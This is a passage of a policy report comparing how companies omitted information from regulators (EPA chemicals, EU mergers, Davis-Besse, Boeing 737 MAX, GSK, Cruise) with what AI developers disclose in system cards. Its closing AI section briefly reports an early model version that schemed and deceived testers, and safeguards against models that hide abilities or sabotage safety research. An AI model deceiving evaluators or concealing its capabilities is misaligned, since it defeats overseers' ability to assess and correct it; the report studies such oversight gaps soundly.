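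Companies gave the EPA an argument that economists would recognise. They said its very high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files for forgotten studies. The EPA denied that it had changed its reading of the law, as some companies claimed, but it offered them a deal. A company that signed up by May 1991, searched its files and handed over what it found would pay fixed amounts:

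- $15,000 for each study of effects in humans;
- $6,000 for each other study;
- no more than $1 million in total, however many studies it submitted.

A senior official had to certify that the final report was "true, accurate, and complete". If the EPA later found a reportable study that the company had withheld, it could impose the usual penalties. The original terms also made companies agree that each study they submitted was a violation. Two months later, the EPA dropped this requirement and let companies neither admit nor deny a violation (EPA 2015). Companies had probably worried that people who had fallen ill could use the admission against them in court.

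The offer could save a company money. If the usual fine for an old study were $1 million, paying a certain $6,000 would be worthwhile whenever the chance of being caught exceeded 0.6%. The cap made the offer even better for a company with many studies to report, since every animal study after about the 167th was free. The EPA used a cap again in a settlement with Hewlett-Packard, which agreed to audit its other sites after a 1998 complaint under the same act. The settlement limited the company's liability for the audit to $600,000, and the company paid the full amount for the violations the audit found, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*.

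The EPA had settled with 123 companies by 1996, according to a 2026 EPA document on the programme's paperwork. Secondary accounts commonly put the number of studies submitted under the programme above 10,000. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* gives a total of over 20,000 substantial-risk submissions of all kinds since 1977. If both figures are right and count roughly the same thing, this one programme produced about half of all the substantial-risk reports the EPA has received since then.

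This suggests that companies had complied poorly for 14 years, but the number of studies overstates how much they had deliberately hidden. The terms encouraged companies to send in everything doubtful, because holding back a study risked the full penalty, while submitting it cost $6,000 or nothing. Companies and the EPA also disagreed about what the law required, and they still do. In 2026, 3M complained that the guidance was ambiguous, and the EPA agreed in its *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal* that the guidance was due for an update. Companies had therefore failed to submit some of the 1991 studies earlier because they honestly disagreed about the law or had forgotten the files. However, the programme reached only companies that volunteered, and a company with a truly damaging study might have stayed out to avoid lawsuits that the EPA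 could not settle.

The episode is the best evidence in any of these records that leniency can bring out old omissions. But the same notice also warned that the EPA would actively pursue companies that did not take part. Without that threat, companies would have had little reason to report a study that nobody else knew about and pay even $6,000 for it.

The EPA later adopted a permanent policy of reducing fines for companies that find and report their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) lists the objections to it: the policy is only a guideline, so a company cannot hold the EPA to the reduction, and it does not cover violations that cause serious harm. Companies have mostly used it to report small violations, as the title suggests. Such a policy gives companies the least reason to report serious omissions, which are the ones the public would benefit most from knowing about.

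### Misleading the European Commission about mergers

The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has a longer record of punishing misleading information in merger control. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and answer its questions before they can complete the deal. If they intentionally or negligently supply incorrect or misleading information, it can fine them up to 1% of their turnover. It has fined three companies for this under the current merger regulation, which dates from 2004.

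| Company and year of fine | What it told the Commission | How the truth came out | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017 | It could not reliably match users' Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically | WhatsApp announced in 2016 that it would link the accounts | €110 million |
| General Electric, 2019 | It was not developing a more powerful offshore wind turbine | A third party revealed that it was already offering one to customers | €52 million |
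| Sigma-Aldrich, 2021 | It left a research project, iCap, out of its description of a business it had to sell | The buyer complained | €7.5 million |

Sigma-Aldrich, a maker of laboratory chemicals, came closest to selective reporting. In 2015 the European Commission allowed the German company Merck to buy it on condition that part of Sigma-Aldrich's business be sold to a competitor. Sigma-Aldrich left iCap, a research project closely linked to that part, out of the sale and out of its answers to two requests for information. CMS's *Violation of merger control procedural rules* reports that the Commission saw signs that Sigma-Aldrich intended to keep the project from the competitor. The Commission dropped its case against Merck, which had no access to Sigma-Aldrich's research before the deal closed.

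Honeywell, the buyer, took over the business in December 2015. According to the European Commission's decision, the trustee monitoring the sale told the Commission within two months that Honeywell considered iCap vital to the business. The law firm Slaughter and May (2021) reports that the Commission treated the infringements as particularly serious partly because the project was secret, so Sigma-Aldrich was the only possible source of information about it.

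The Commission's reviewers did not uncover any of the three omissions while examining the deals. Each came to light through a product launch, a market contact or a disappointed buyer. Other merging companies may have misled the Commission about things that no competitor or customer had reason to notice, and three fines among several thousand notified deals provide almost no evidence of how many did. A missing weapons test is less likely to come to light this way, because no rival bought the results and no product launch will expose the omission, though an employee might reveal it.

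Before 2004 the maximum fine for misleading information in a merger case was €50,000. The new regulation raised it several thousandfold for the largest companies, but this did not stop Facebook from misleading the Commission in 2014, Sigma-Aldrich in 2015 or General Electric in early 2017. The Commission fined nobody for misleading information under the new regulation until May 2017, when it announced Facebook's fine, and all three companies had supplied their information by then. Companies may have been more careful since, but the Commission has also opened investigations into information supplied by the insulation maker Kingspan, in 2022, and by the investment firm KKR, in 2025. Omissions can take years to surface, so it is hard to tell whether companies have recently behaved better or their omissions have not yet been found.

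Facebook paid a fine of roughly 0.4% of its annual turnover, and General Electric paid about 0.05%, a twentieth of the maximum. The Commission fined Facebook even though it would have approved the purchase of WhatsApp anyway, since it had considered what would happen if the accounts could be matched. This suggests that it would not excuse an AI developer merely because the missing results would have changed nothing. But a fine might be too small to deter a developer. One with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum of €600 million under the AI Act, and a twentieth of that is €30 million, less than the $50 million that the developer in the earlier example would lose by delaying its launch. A different department of the Commission handles AI, and it may set its fines differently.

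### Reviews of corporate deterrence

Sally Simpson and colleagues published a systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime for the Campbell Collaboration in 2014. They found little sign that laws or punishments reduced corporate offending much on their own. Regular inspections combined with advice or education for the industry looked more promising. In a 2016 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, Natalie Schell-Busey, Simpson and others found that single measures had mixed effects, while combinations of measures reduced offending more consistently.

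The reviews cover offences such as pollution, unsafe workplaces and fraud, and few of the underlying studies concern what companies leave out of reports. They also rely mostly on recorded violations. Inspectors who visit more often find more violations, so an effective policy can appear to have failed. Recorded violations can also fall after a fine because companies have learned to hide them better. The reviews also do not show that fines are unnecessary, because regulators who use several measures nearly always include fines.

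The American record on trial results is fairly consistent with the view that a mixture of measures improves compliance. Large fines existed on paper from 2007, and compliance rose as the rules became clearer, outsiders began to publish rankings and the FDA sent reminders. Three in ten covered trials still have no reported results. The 1991 chemical programme combined the threat of penalties with a discount on them and a signed certificate, and companies responded within months. Among the laws on frontier AI, Illinois's comes closest to such a mixture, because it adds an annual audit to publication duties and fines.

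## Cases in which regulators were misled by omission

Five well-documented cases, from nuclear power, aviation, medicine and driverless cars, show how companies came to leave information out of their reports. In four of the five, someone in government had part of the missing information while the officials who needed it relied on an incomplete account.

### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio keeps its reactor core in a steel vessel with a domed lid called the head. Control rods pass through 69 nozzles in the head. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if the water leaks. In the 1990s, nozzles at plants of this type began to crack, and engineers feared that one could break off and shoot out, letting the coolant escape.

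In August 2001 the NRC issued a bulletin requiring operators to report how vulnerable their plants were and what inspections they had done. Any operator that did not plan to inspect its reactor head by 31 December had to justify running longer. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary wanted to wait for a shutdown already scheduled for early 2002. According to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), it sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections showed the plant was safe until then. The NRC agreed to let the plant run until mid-February.

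The letters made the inspections of 1996, 1998 and 2000 sound far more thorough than they had been. Prosecutors alleged that the company's staff claimed to have inspected areas of the head they could not inspect and to have completed corrosion checks they had not done. Captions on photographs sent to the NRC wrongly suggested that the head was generally easy to see. The company also omitted facts, most importantly that boric acid deposits had hidden part of the head. A reviewer who knew this would have asked what was underneath.

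In March 2002 workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel head. Leaking coolant had eaten through the steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's bulletin had helped bring about the inspection, but the agency did not establish that FirstEnergy's letters were misleading until after workers had found the cavity. Its inspector general later reported that an NRC inspector had seen a company document with a photograph of rust-coloured deposits during the 2000 shutdown and had not grasped its importance. The inspector general also concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced the NRC's decision to let the plant run into February, so fuller answers might not have changed that decision. The usual test of materiality requires only that they could have changed it.

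FirstEnergy's answers had to meet the NRC's completeness rule, and the federal false-statement law applied to the people who wrote them. In 2005 the company paid a $5.45 million civil penalty for both the misleading answers and the damage to the reactor head. In 2006 it agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, an amount the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) described as a record. As part of the deal, it admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* also acknowledged the company's cooperation and repairs.

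Prosecutors said the $28 million reflected the revenue FirstEnergy had gained by delaying the inspection. Spread over the 46 days from 31 December to 15 February, it comes to about $600,000 a day, roughly what a reactor of that size would earn from selling electricity. Even with the civil penalty added, a company weighing the same choice would profit on average from delaying unless its chance of being caught exceeded about 84%. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost around $600 million, but FirstEnergy would have had to pay most of that whenever somebody found the hole.

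Prosecutors charged two former employees, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, and a contractor, Rodney Cook. A design engineer, Prasoon Goyal, accepted a deferred prosecution. Juries convicted Geisen in 2007 and Siemaszko in 2008, and acquitted Cook. Both convicted men received probation and small fines, and Geisen also served four months of home confinement. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit rejected Geisen's objection to a jury instruction that treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* describes Siemaszko as the whistleblower in the case, and his conviction may discourage other engineers from coming forward.

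The NRC also barred Geisen from the nuclear industry for five years, but its own licensing board lifted the ban in 2009 because the agency's staff had not proved he knew the statements were false. A jury had already convicted him under a stricter standard of proof. The board and the jury could disagree because several people had contributed to the letters and each knew only part of the plant's history.

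In 2003 the NRC ordered every operator of this type of reactor to inspect the reactor head by specified methods at set intervals. The completeness rule did not change. The order was probably more useful than changing the rule, since the agency no longer had to rely on a company's description of an inspection the company had designed itself.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Evaluators at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decide how much training pilots need to move from an older version of an aircraft to a new one. Boeing wanted them to require only a short computer course for the MAX, because flight simulator training would cost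 airlines much more. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had ordered more than 200 of the aircraft, $1 million off each one if simulator training became necessary.

Boeing first told the evaluators that MCAS would operate only in a rare manoeuvre at high speed. It then redesigned the software to work at low speeds too, including just after take-off. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, noticed this in a simulator in November 2016. He messaged a colleague that he had in effect lied to the regulators without knowing it. He did not correct what he had told them. Two months later he asked the evaluators to delete MCAS from their report because, he said, it operated far outside normal flight. They did, and airlines' training materials left it out.

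Boeing had told the FAA engineers who were deciding whether the aircraft was airworthy that it had expanded MCAS. It had not told the evaluators in another part of the agency, whose decision could have cost Boeing money. The evaluators had no way of telling that their colleagues had a newer description, and they learned about the change after the first crash. A completeness rule that treats disclosure to one part of an agency as disclosure to all of it would not catch this omission.

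In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA. The charge did not depend on a rule requiring Boeing to report the redesign to the evaluators. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and $243.6 million to the government as a penalty. As with FirstEnergy, prosecutors based the penalty on the company's gain, setting it equal to the government's estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training.

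Prosecutors tried only one individual, Forkner, whom they charged with defrauding Boeing's airline customers. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign, that his message concerned a faulty simulator, and that the company had made him a scapegoat. The verdict did not settle whether he had misled the FAA, because jurors had to decide whether he had schemed to take money from airlines. Nobody went to prison, although Boeing had admitted that its employees deceived the regulator.

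The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* covers the case against Boeing itself, which lasted almost five more years. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor held that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed the people who died, which made their families crime victims with a right to be consulted. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off a MAX in flight, the department found that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the terms. The department signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025 and asked him to dismiss the charge, which he did that November.

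The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) describes the 2025 agreement as requiring Boeing to pay $1.1 billion in fines, but most of that was money for the families and for Boeing's own compliance work. The new criminal penalty accounted for $243.6 million. In March 2026, the court refused the families' request to set aside both agreements and reverse the dismissal. It held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended it, that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement, and that the law on victims' rights did not let an appeals court review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. The court declined to rehear the case in May, and its decision took effect in June.

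By then, Congress had passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. It requires a manufacturer seeking approval for a large airliner to give the FAA details of any system that changes the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The manufacturer must also disclose any new information or design change that would materially alter what it has already submitted. The first duty covers the type of system that Boeing played down, and the second would have covered the redesign. A charge of concealment requires a specific duty to disclose, and a future prosecutor could rely on either of these.

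The penalties are weak relative to the duties. The FAA can fine a manufacturer up to $1 million for each knowing violation, the same amount Boeing stood to lose on a single aircraft sold to Southwest. It must also revoke the licence of an airline pilot who knowingly makes a false statement on the manufacturer's behalf. The threat of losing his career may well deter a technical pilot, but revocation does not penalise the managers who set his targets.

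### GlaxoSmithKline and paroxetine

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold the antidepressant paroxetine as Seroxat in Britain and Paxil in the United States. The company's trials in children and adolescents indicated that the drug did not work for them and increased suicidal behaviour. GSK gave the data to Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in May 2003, according to Chemist + Druggist's *GSK avoids Seroxat prosecution*. Regulators had never approved the drug for under-18s, but doctors were prescribing it to about 7,000 of them. The MHRA said GSK had known as early as 1998 that the drug was ineffective for childhood depression, and opened a criminal investigation into whether the company had withheld what it knew.

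The investigation lasted four years and covered more than a million pages of evidence, according to the MHRA statement reposted by Healthy Life Essex (2008). It ended on 6 March 2008, when a minister told Parliament that prosecutors saw no realistic prospect of a conviction (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2008). GSK (2008) maintained that it had acted properly and had informed regulators when it identified a potential risk.

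From February 2002, every drug company's "qualified person", the specialist it had to employ to supply safety information, committed an offence by withholding information that the EU medicines code required. The code covered anything relevant to a drug's benefits and risks, including post-approval safety studies. But it defined those studies as ones that followed the terms of the drug's licence, and it described the purpose of safety monitoring in terms of "normal conditions of use". The MHRA's lawyers therefore thought that a trial in children, whom the licence did not cover, might fall outside the duty.

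Head of Legal, a blog on British law, disputed this the next day. It pointed out that the duty covered any other information on benefits and risks, so the definition of a safety study could not limit the duty. It also argued that the normal use of a drug includes how doctors commonly use it, since otherwise the regulator could not withdraw a medicine that was killing patients who took it slightly too often. These arguments seem stronger than the MHRA's as a reading of a public health law. A criminal court might still have given GSK the benefit of the doubt, much as the D.C. Circuit did for Safavian, who had no clear warning of what he had to disclose.

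Investigators faced another obstacle when GSK's staff declined to be interviewed under caution. *Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data*, by McGoey and Jackson, concludes that there were significant gaps in the duty of candour that people had assumed drug companies owed the regulator.

The case would have been easier under American drug law, which requires sponsors to report studies of unapproved uses. The British gap resembles the one SB 53 leaves for tests that a developer runs outside its own framework. Under either law, the company could argue that the rules did not cover the study that produced the worrying results.

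The minister promised to press for a stronger EU directive and to amend British law in the meantime. The MHRA also wrote to GSK and industry bodies urging companies to disclose anything relevant to protecting health, regardless of what the law required. That October the agency announced an amendment on when companies must report new information that could affect the evaluation of a drug, according to a paper by McGoey and Jackson that the campaigner Fiddaman (2009) quotes.

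GSK was sued and prosecuted under marketing and fraud laws for what it had told doctors and patients, but it was not prosecuted under the reporting law for its delay in telling the regulator. New York's attorney general sued the company in 2004 over its handling of the paediatric data, and GSK settled by agreeing to publish summaries of studies of all its products online, according to the Pink Sheet's *U.K. declines to prosecute GSK over paroxetine data*. In 2012 it pleaded guilty in the United States to selling Paxil with misleading labelling about its use in under-18s, and paid a fine of almost $160 million. Prosecutors alleged that it had helped to publish an article presenting a failed trial as a success and had not made the data from two other failed trials available.

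### GlaxoSmithKline and rosiglitazone

GSK's 2012 plea also included a charge over its reports to the FDA on rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia. Between 2001 and 2007 the company left some studies out of its annual reports to the agency. The omitted studies included two begun because European regulators were worried about the drug's effect on the heart, according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012).

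FDA inspectors found the omissions at GSK's American headquarters between August and November 2007. *Garnier (GSK) Warned Yet Again!* (Fiddaman, 2008) reproduces part of the agency's warning letter, which cites the rules on reporting side effects and on annual reports. *U.S. FDA says Glaxo failed to report Avandia data* (Richwine) reported that GSK had not disclosed nine studies until September 2007 and had left another 11 out of its annual reports, although the FDA already had that information in other forms.

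GSK called the omissions inadvertent, and the FDA did not accuse it of hiding anything. In Vivo Blog (2008) quotes the agency's complaint that GSK "lacked appropriate knowledge of the studies". Investigators might never have proved intent in a company that could not keep track of its own trials, but failing to file a required report is a misdemeanour even without intent. American prosecutors therefore obtained a $242.6 million fine for an omission that the company said was accidental. British investigators obtained no penalty for an omission that they believed was serious.

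GSK stressed that the FDA had received all the information before it decided in November 2007 to keep the drug on the market with a stronger warning about heart attacks. This is a reasonable point in mitigation, but an annual report is meant to let reviewers see trends across a drug's studies, and they cannot do that if the data are scattered among other filings. Later evidence favoured the drug, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of the restrictions it had imposed since 2007. GSK had still broken the law, because the duty to report a study does not depend on what the study finds.

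GSK's *GlaxoSmithKline Confirms Receipt of FDA Warning Letter on Regulatory Reporting* (2008) describes the inspection as routine. It may have been, but the inspectors had good reason to look closely at Avandia. The inspection began three months after a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* linked the drug to heart attacks and staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2010) started their own inquiry.

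The fine, for omissions that went back six years, was about 16% of Avandia's global sales in 2007. GSK paid a further $657 million to settle claims that it had misled doctors about the drug's safety, according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. GSK also promised to publish all its studies in people, to reclaim up to three years of performance pay from executives involved in serious misconduct, and to have its board certify each year that its compliance programme worked. These terms bound only GSK, but Congress had already passed a law in 2007 on posting trial results that applies to every company.

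GSK was the only defendant in the criminal case. Prosecutors had already failed to convict one of its senior lawyers, Lauren Stevens, in a related matter. When the FDA asked GSK how it was promoting another antidepressant, Wellbutrin, Stevens answered without handing over some of the slides that the company's paid speakers had used. Prosecutors charged her with obstruction and making false statements, but in 2011 the judge acquitted her before the case reached the jury, because the evidence showed that she had relied in good faith on outside lawyers. Taking legal advice on what to leave out can therefore make a company's employees much harder to prosecute.

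### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, leaving her badly injured.

A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, required Cruise to report such a crash within a day, file an update on the tenth day and report material new information monthly. On the reporting form, NHTSA asked for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Neither Cruise's first report nor its ten-day update mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it to NHTSA in a written report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

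Cruise had, however, given the agency a video of the whole incident on the day it filed the first report. Its staff had also tried to show officials the video on a call that morning, but technical problems stopped the part with the dragging from playing, and nobody described it. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging by then, and that the company had meant to rely on the video instead of describing what happened. They attributed the omission to poor leadership and hostility towards regulators rather than a plan to deceive.

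Prosecutors took a harsher view and charged Cruise with providing a false record to obstruct a federal investigation. Cruise admitted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement in November 2024. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reasons that leaving out the dragging made the report inaccurate, even if everything it said about the crash was true, because the form had asked what happened after the crash. Of the five cases, this one most clearly shows that an omission can be a punishable falsehood when the regulator has asked a specific question. It also shows that sending a regulator the raw evidence does not excuse a summary that omits the most serious part.

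Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000. For at least two years, it had to report regularly to NHTSA on its operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. It also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about minor collisions. Prosecutors credited Cruise with publishing its internal investigation and ensuring that the employees responsible no longer worked there. They charged no individuals.

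California's response did Cruise the most damage. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* reports that the video Cruise showed state regulators ended when the car first stopped, though Cruise insisted at the time that it had shown them the whole video. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another government agency and suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday.

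In a separate case, the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, could have fined Cruise $1.5 million. Cruise offered $75,000, Fortune (2024) reported, and eventually paid $112,500. By then it had lost much of its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

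The case did not lead to a stricter federal reporting rule, and in 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. A longer deadline might produce better first reports, but Cruise did not lack time, because its staff knew about the dragging before they filed anything.

### How the omissions surfaced and what they cost

The table sets the sanction in each case beside the best available measure of what the company had at stake.

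| Case | What exposed the omission | Sanction on the company | What was at stake | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Plant workers found a hole in the reactor head | $28 million and a $5.45 million civil penalty | About $28 million in revenue from the delay | Two convicted, one acquitted, one deferred prosecution |
| Boeing 737 MAX | A fatal crash | Penalties of $243.6 million in 2021 and again in 2025, plus compensation | $243.6 million in simulator training | One acquitted |
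| Paroxetine (UK) | GSK handed over its data | None | Sales for use in children, and a planned application to license it | None charged |
| Rosiglitazone | An FDA inspection | $242.6 million fine | $1.56 billion in sales in 2007 alone | None charged |
| Cruise | A video that Cruise had supplied, and contact between agencies | About $2.1 million in federal and state penalties | A business that had cost over $10 billion | None charged, but the staff responsible left |

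Regulators discovered only one of the five omissions through their own checks, and in that case a published study had already drawn attention to the drug. NHTSA deserves partial credit in the Cruise case because it could compare the report with the video, but it had the video only because Cruise had sent it. In the other three cases, the regulator learned of the problem from an accident, the discovery of a hole, or the company itself.

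This count may be unfair to regulators, because famous cases tend to be those in which routine checks failed. When an official notices a gap in a filing and the company fills it, the matter usually ends with a letter and attracts no attention. Richwine reported that the FDA sends dozens of warning letters a year and resolves most of the problems without further action. But the table also leaves out omissions that nobody discovered, so it cannot show what share of all omissions regulators catch.

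The same problem affects any comparison of sanctions, since a prosecutor is more likely to take up an omission that preceded a disaster. Even in this group the fines were not large. For Davis-Besse and for Boeing in 2021, the Justice Department set its main penalty at about what the company had gained, which would deter only a company that was almost certain to be caught. Boeing's second penalty doubled the total, which would deter only a company that thought it had a more than even chance of being caught. But the Justice Department imposed that penalty only after Boeing had broken the first agreement, so a company deciding what to tell a regulator would not have counted on it.

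The larger losses came from the grounding of Boeing's airliner, which lasted 20 months in the United States and cost more than $20 billion, and from the suspension of Cruise's permit within weeks. Boeing would have lost much of that money even if it had reported everything, because the aircraft was dangerous. Cruise's case is better evidence that withholding information can itself be ruinous, because the state gave misrepresentation as one of its grounds for the suspension. The state could act quickly, without proving a crime, because Cruise needed its permission to operate.

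Prosecutors tried four people over these five omissions. Juries convicted two of them, both at Davis-Besse, and neither went to prison. All four defendants were engineers, technical staff or managers below the top of their companies. More senior people benefited most from keeping a plant running or a pilot training course short, but prosecutors apparently could not show that they knew what the reports had left out.

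Which omissions became cases also depended on chance. If the leak at Davis-Besse had been slower, workers might have repaired a cracked nozzle in March 2002 without finding anything unusual underneath. The NRC would have had little reason to re-examine the five letters, and FirstEnergy would have kept the revenue from its extra weeks of operation.

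## What AI developers have reported and left out

Most of what outsiders know about the dangers of AI models comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. No American law required developers to publish them until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer that left out a bad result before then usually broke no more than a voluntary promise, so most known omissions were lawful. The first prominent allegations of illegal conduct date from 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

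### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers made the indicators more demanding and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall does not mean every developer became more secretive.

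The index also covers topics other than danger, including training data and energy use, and it measures whether a company discloses a kind of information rather than whether it discloses all of it. A developer could earn credit for publishing ten weapons tests when it had run twelve. Like the journal editors who received antidepressant papers, readers of system cards have no list of trials to check the results against.

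*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models. It found that developers wrote little about social harms and covered some subjects, including bias, less over time. Independent researchers filled some of these gaps, but they lacked information that only the developer had, such as where the training data came from.

### Choosing the tests and the version

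A developer that does not test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, has no bad results to report. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in mid-2025 that only three of the seven companies it assessed (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published substantive tests for such capabilities. Outsiders could not tell whether the other four had run these tests and kept the results private. In economic models of disclosure, companies can profit from staying silent because of this kind of uncertainty.

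A developer can also decide that a model doesn't need a report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. SB 53 leaves less room for this because it defines a frontier model by how much computation was used to train it, though only the developer knows the exact amount.

Developers save many versions of a model during training, and the version they test may differ from the one they release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had run some safety tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. OpenAI replied that the tested and released versions were basically identical. Outsiders had no way to check this, and even a small amount of further training can change how a model responds to dangerous requests.

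The best-documented case of a developer choosing which version's results to report concerns popularity rather than danger. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4. Meta then advertised the second-place ranking of a version tuned for conversation. When the site ranked the version Meta had released, it came 32nd.

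If a developer privately tests 27 equally good versions of a model whose scores differ only through random error, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above that version's true quality. A developer that tested many versions for danger and reported only the mildest result would understate the risk in the same way, even if every number it published was correct.

Some developers report bad results from early versions. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research, an outside tester, had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so much. Anthropic said it had since fixed the main fault. No law had required Anthropic to mention the warning, though readers still have to trust the company about the fix.

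### How hard the testers try

A test can fail to reveal a dangerous ability because the testers gave the model poor tools, vague instructions or too few attempts. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on one part of a test Meta had published of whether models could exploit flaws in software. In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, repeated the test but gave the model a debugger and other tools that a human expert would use, and let it make several attempts. The model then scored 1.00. A developer that published only the first score would have reported its test accurately but given readers little idea of the danger.

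When OpenAI released the model o3 in April 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reported that it had tested o3 for a relatively short time and with simple software around the model, and that it expected more effort to produce better performance. Because METR disclosed this, a careful reader could treat its results as a minimum estimate of o3's abilities. If a developer reports a low score without describing the testers' effort, readers may mistake that score for the most the model can do.

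None of the frontier AI laws specifies how much effort testers must make, and a developer can summarise a weak assessment without revealing its weaknesses. A regulator could ask how many attempts the testers made, what tools they used and whether they had switched off the model's safety training. Without this information, an official cannot tell whether a reassuring result reflects a harmless model or poor testing.

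### When results appear and how developers summarise them

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its model card on 16 April. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card about six weeks later. Both delays broke voluntary norms at most. A large developer that did the same today would probably break SB 53, which requires publication by the release date. An "experimental" label might still help the developer, because the act does not treat a model as deployed when outsiders get access mainly to develop or evaluate it, but that exception would be hard to apply to a release to millions of ordinary users.

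Even a detailed, promptly published card can obscure what the results mean. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, reviewed what the leading developers had published about dangerous capabilities. He argued that they often reported quite strong scores, then concluded that the model was not dangerous without explaining why. They also rarely said what result would have changed their minds. The developers may have had good reasons, but an official reading such a card cannot tell whether they reached the conclusion carefully or because it was convenient.

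Developers can also influence what outside testers publish. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, because OpenAI had shared confidential information with METR. METR could not have done such a thorough evaluation without that information. But when a report needs the developer's approval, readers have to ask whether an alarming version would have been published.

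### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous promise

Under SB 53, part of a developer's legal duty depends on the wording of its own framework. The first public dispute over such wording began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it had placed in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets these categories, calls for special safeguards at that level in case a model deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

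Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards in its safety framework. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had clarified in the model's safety report that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

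OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. It had written the threshold, clarified it in the same report that announced the result, and chosen the tests that decided whether the model crossed it. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, found the framework unambiguous.

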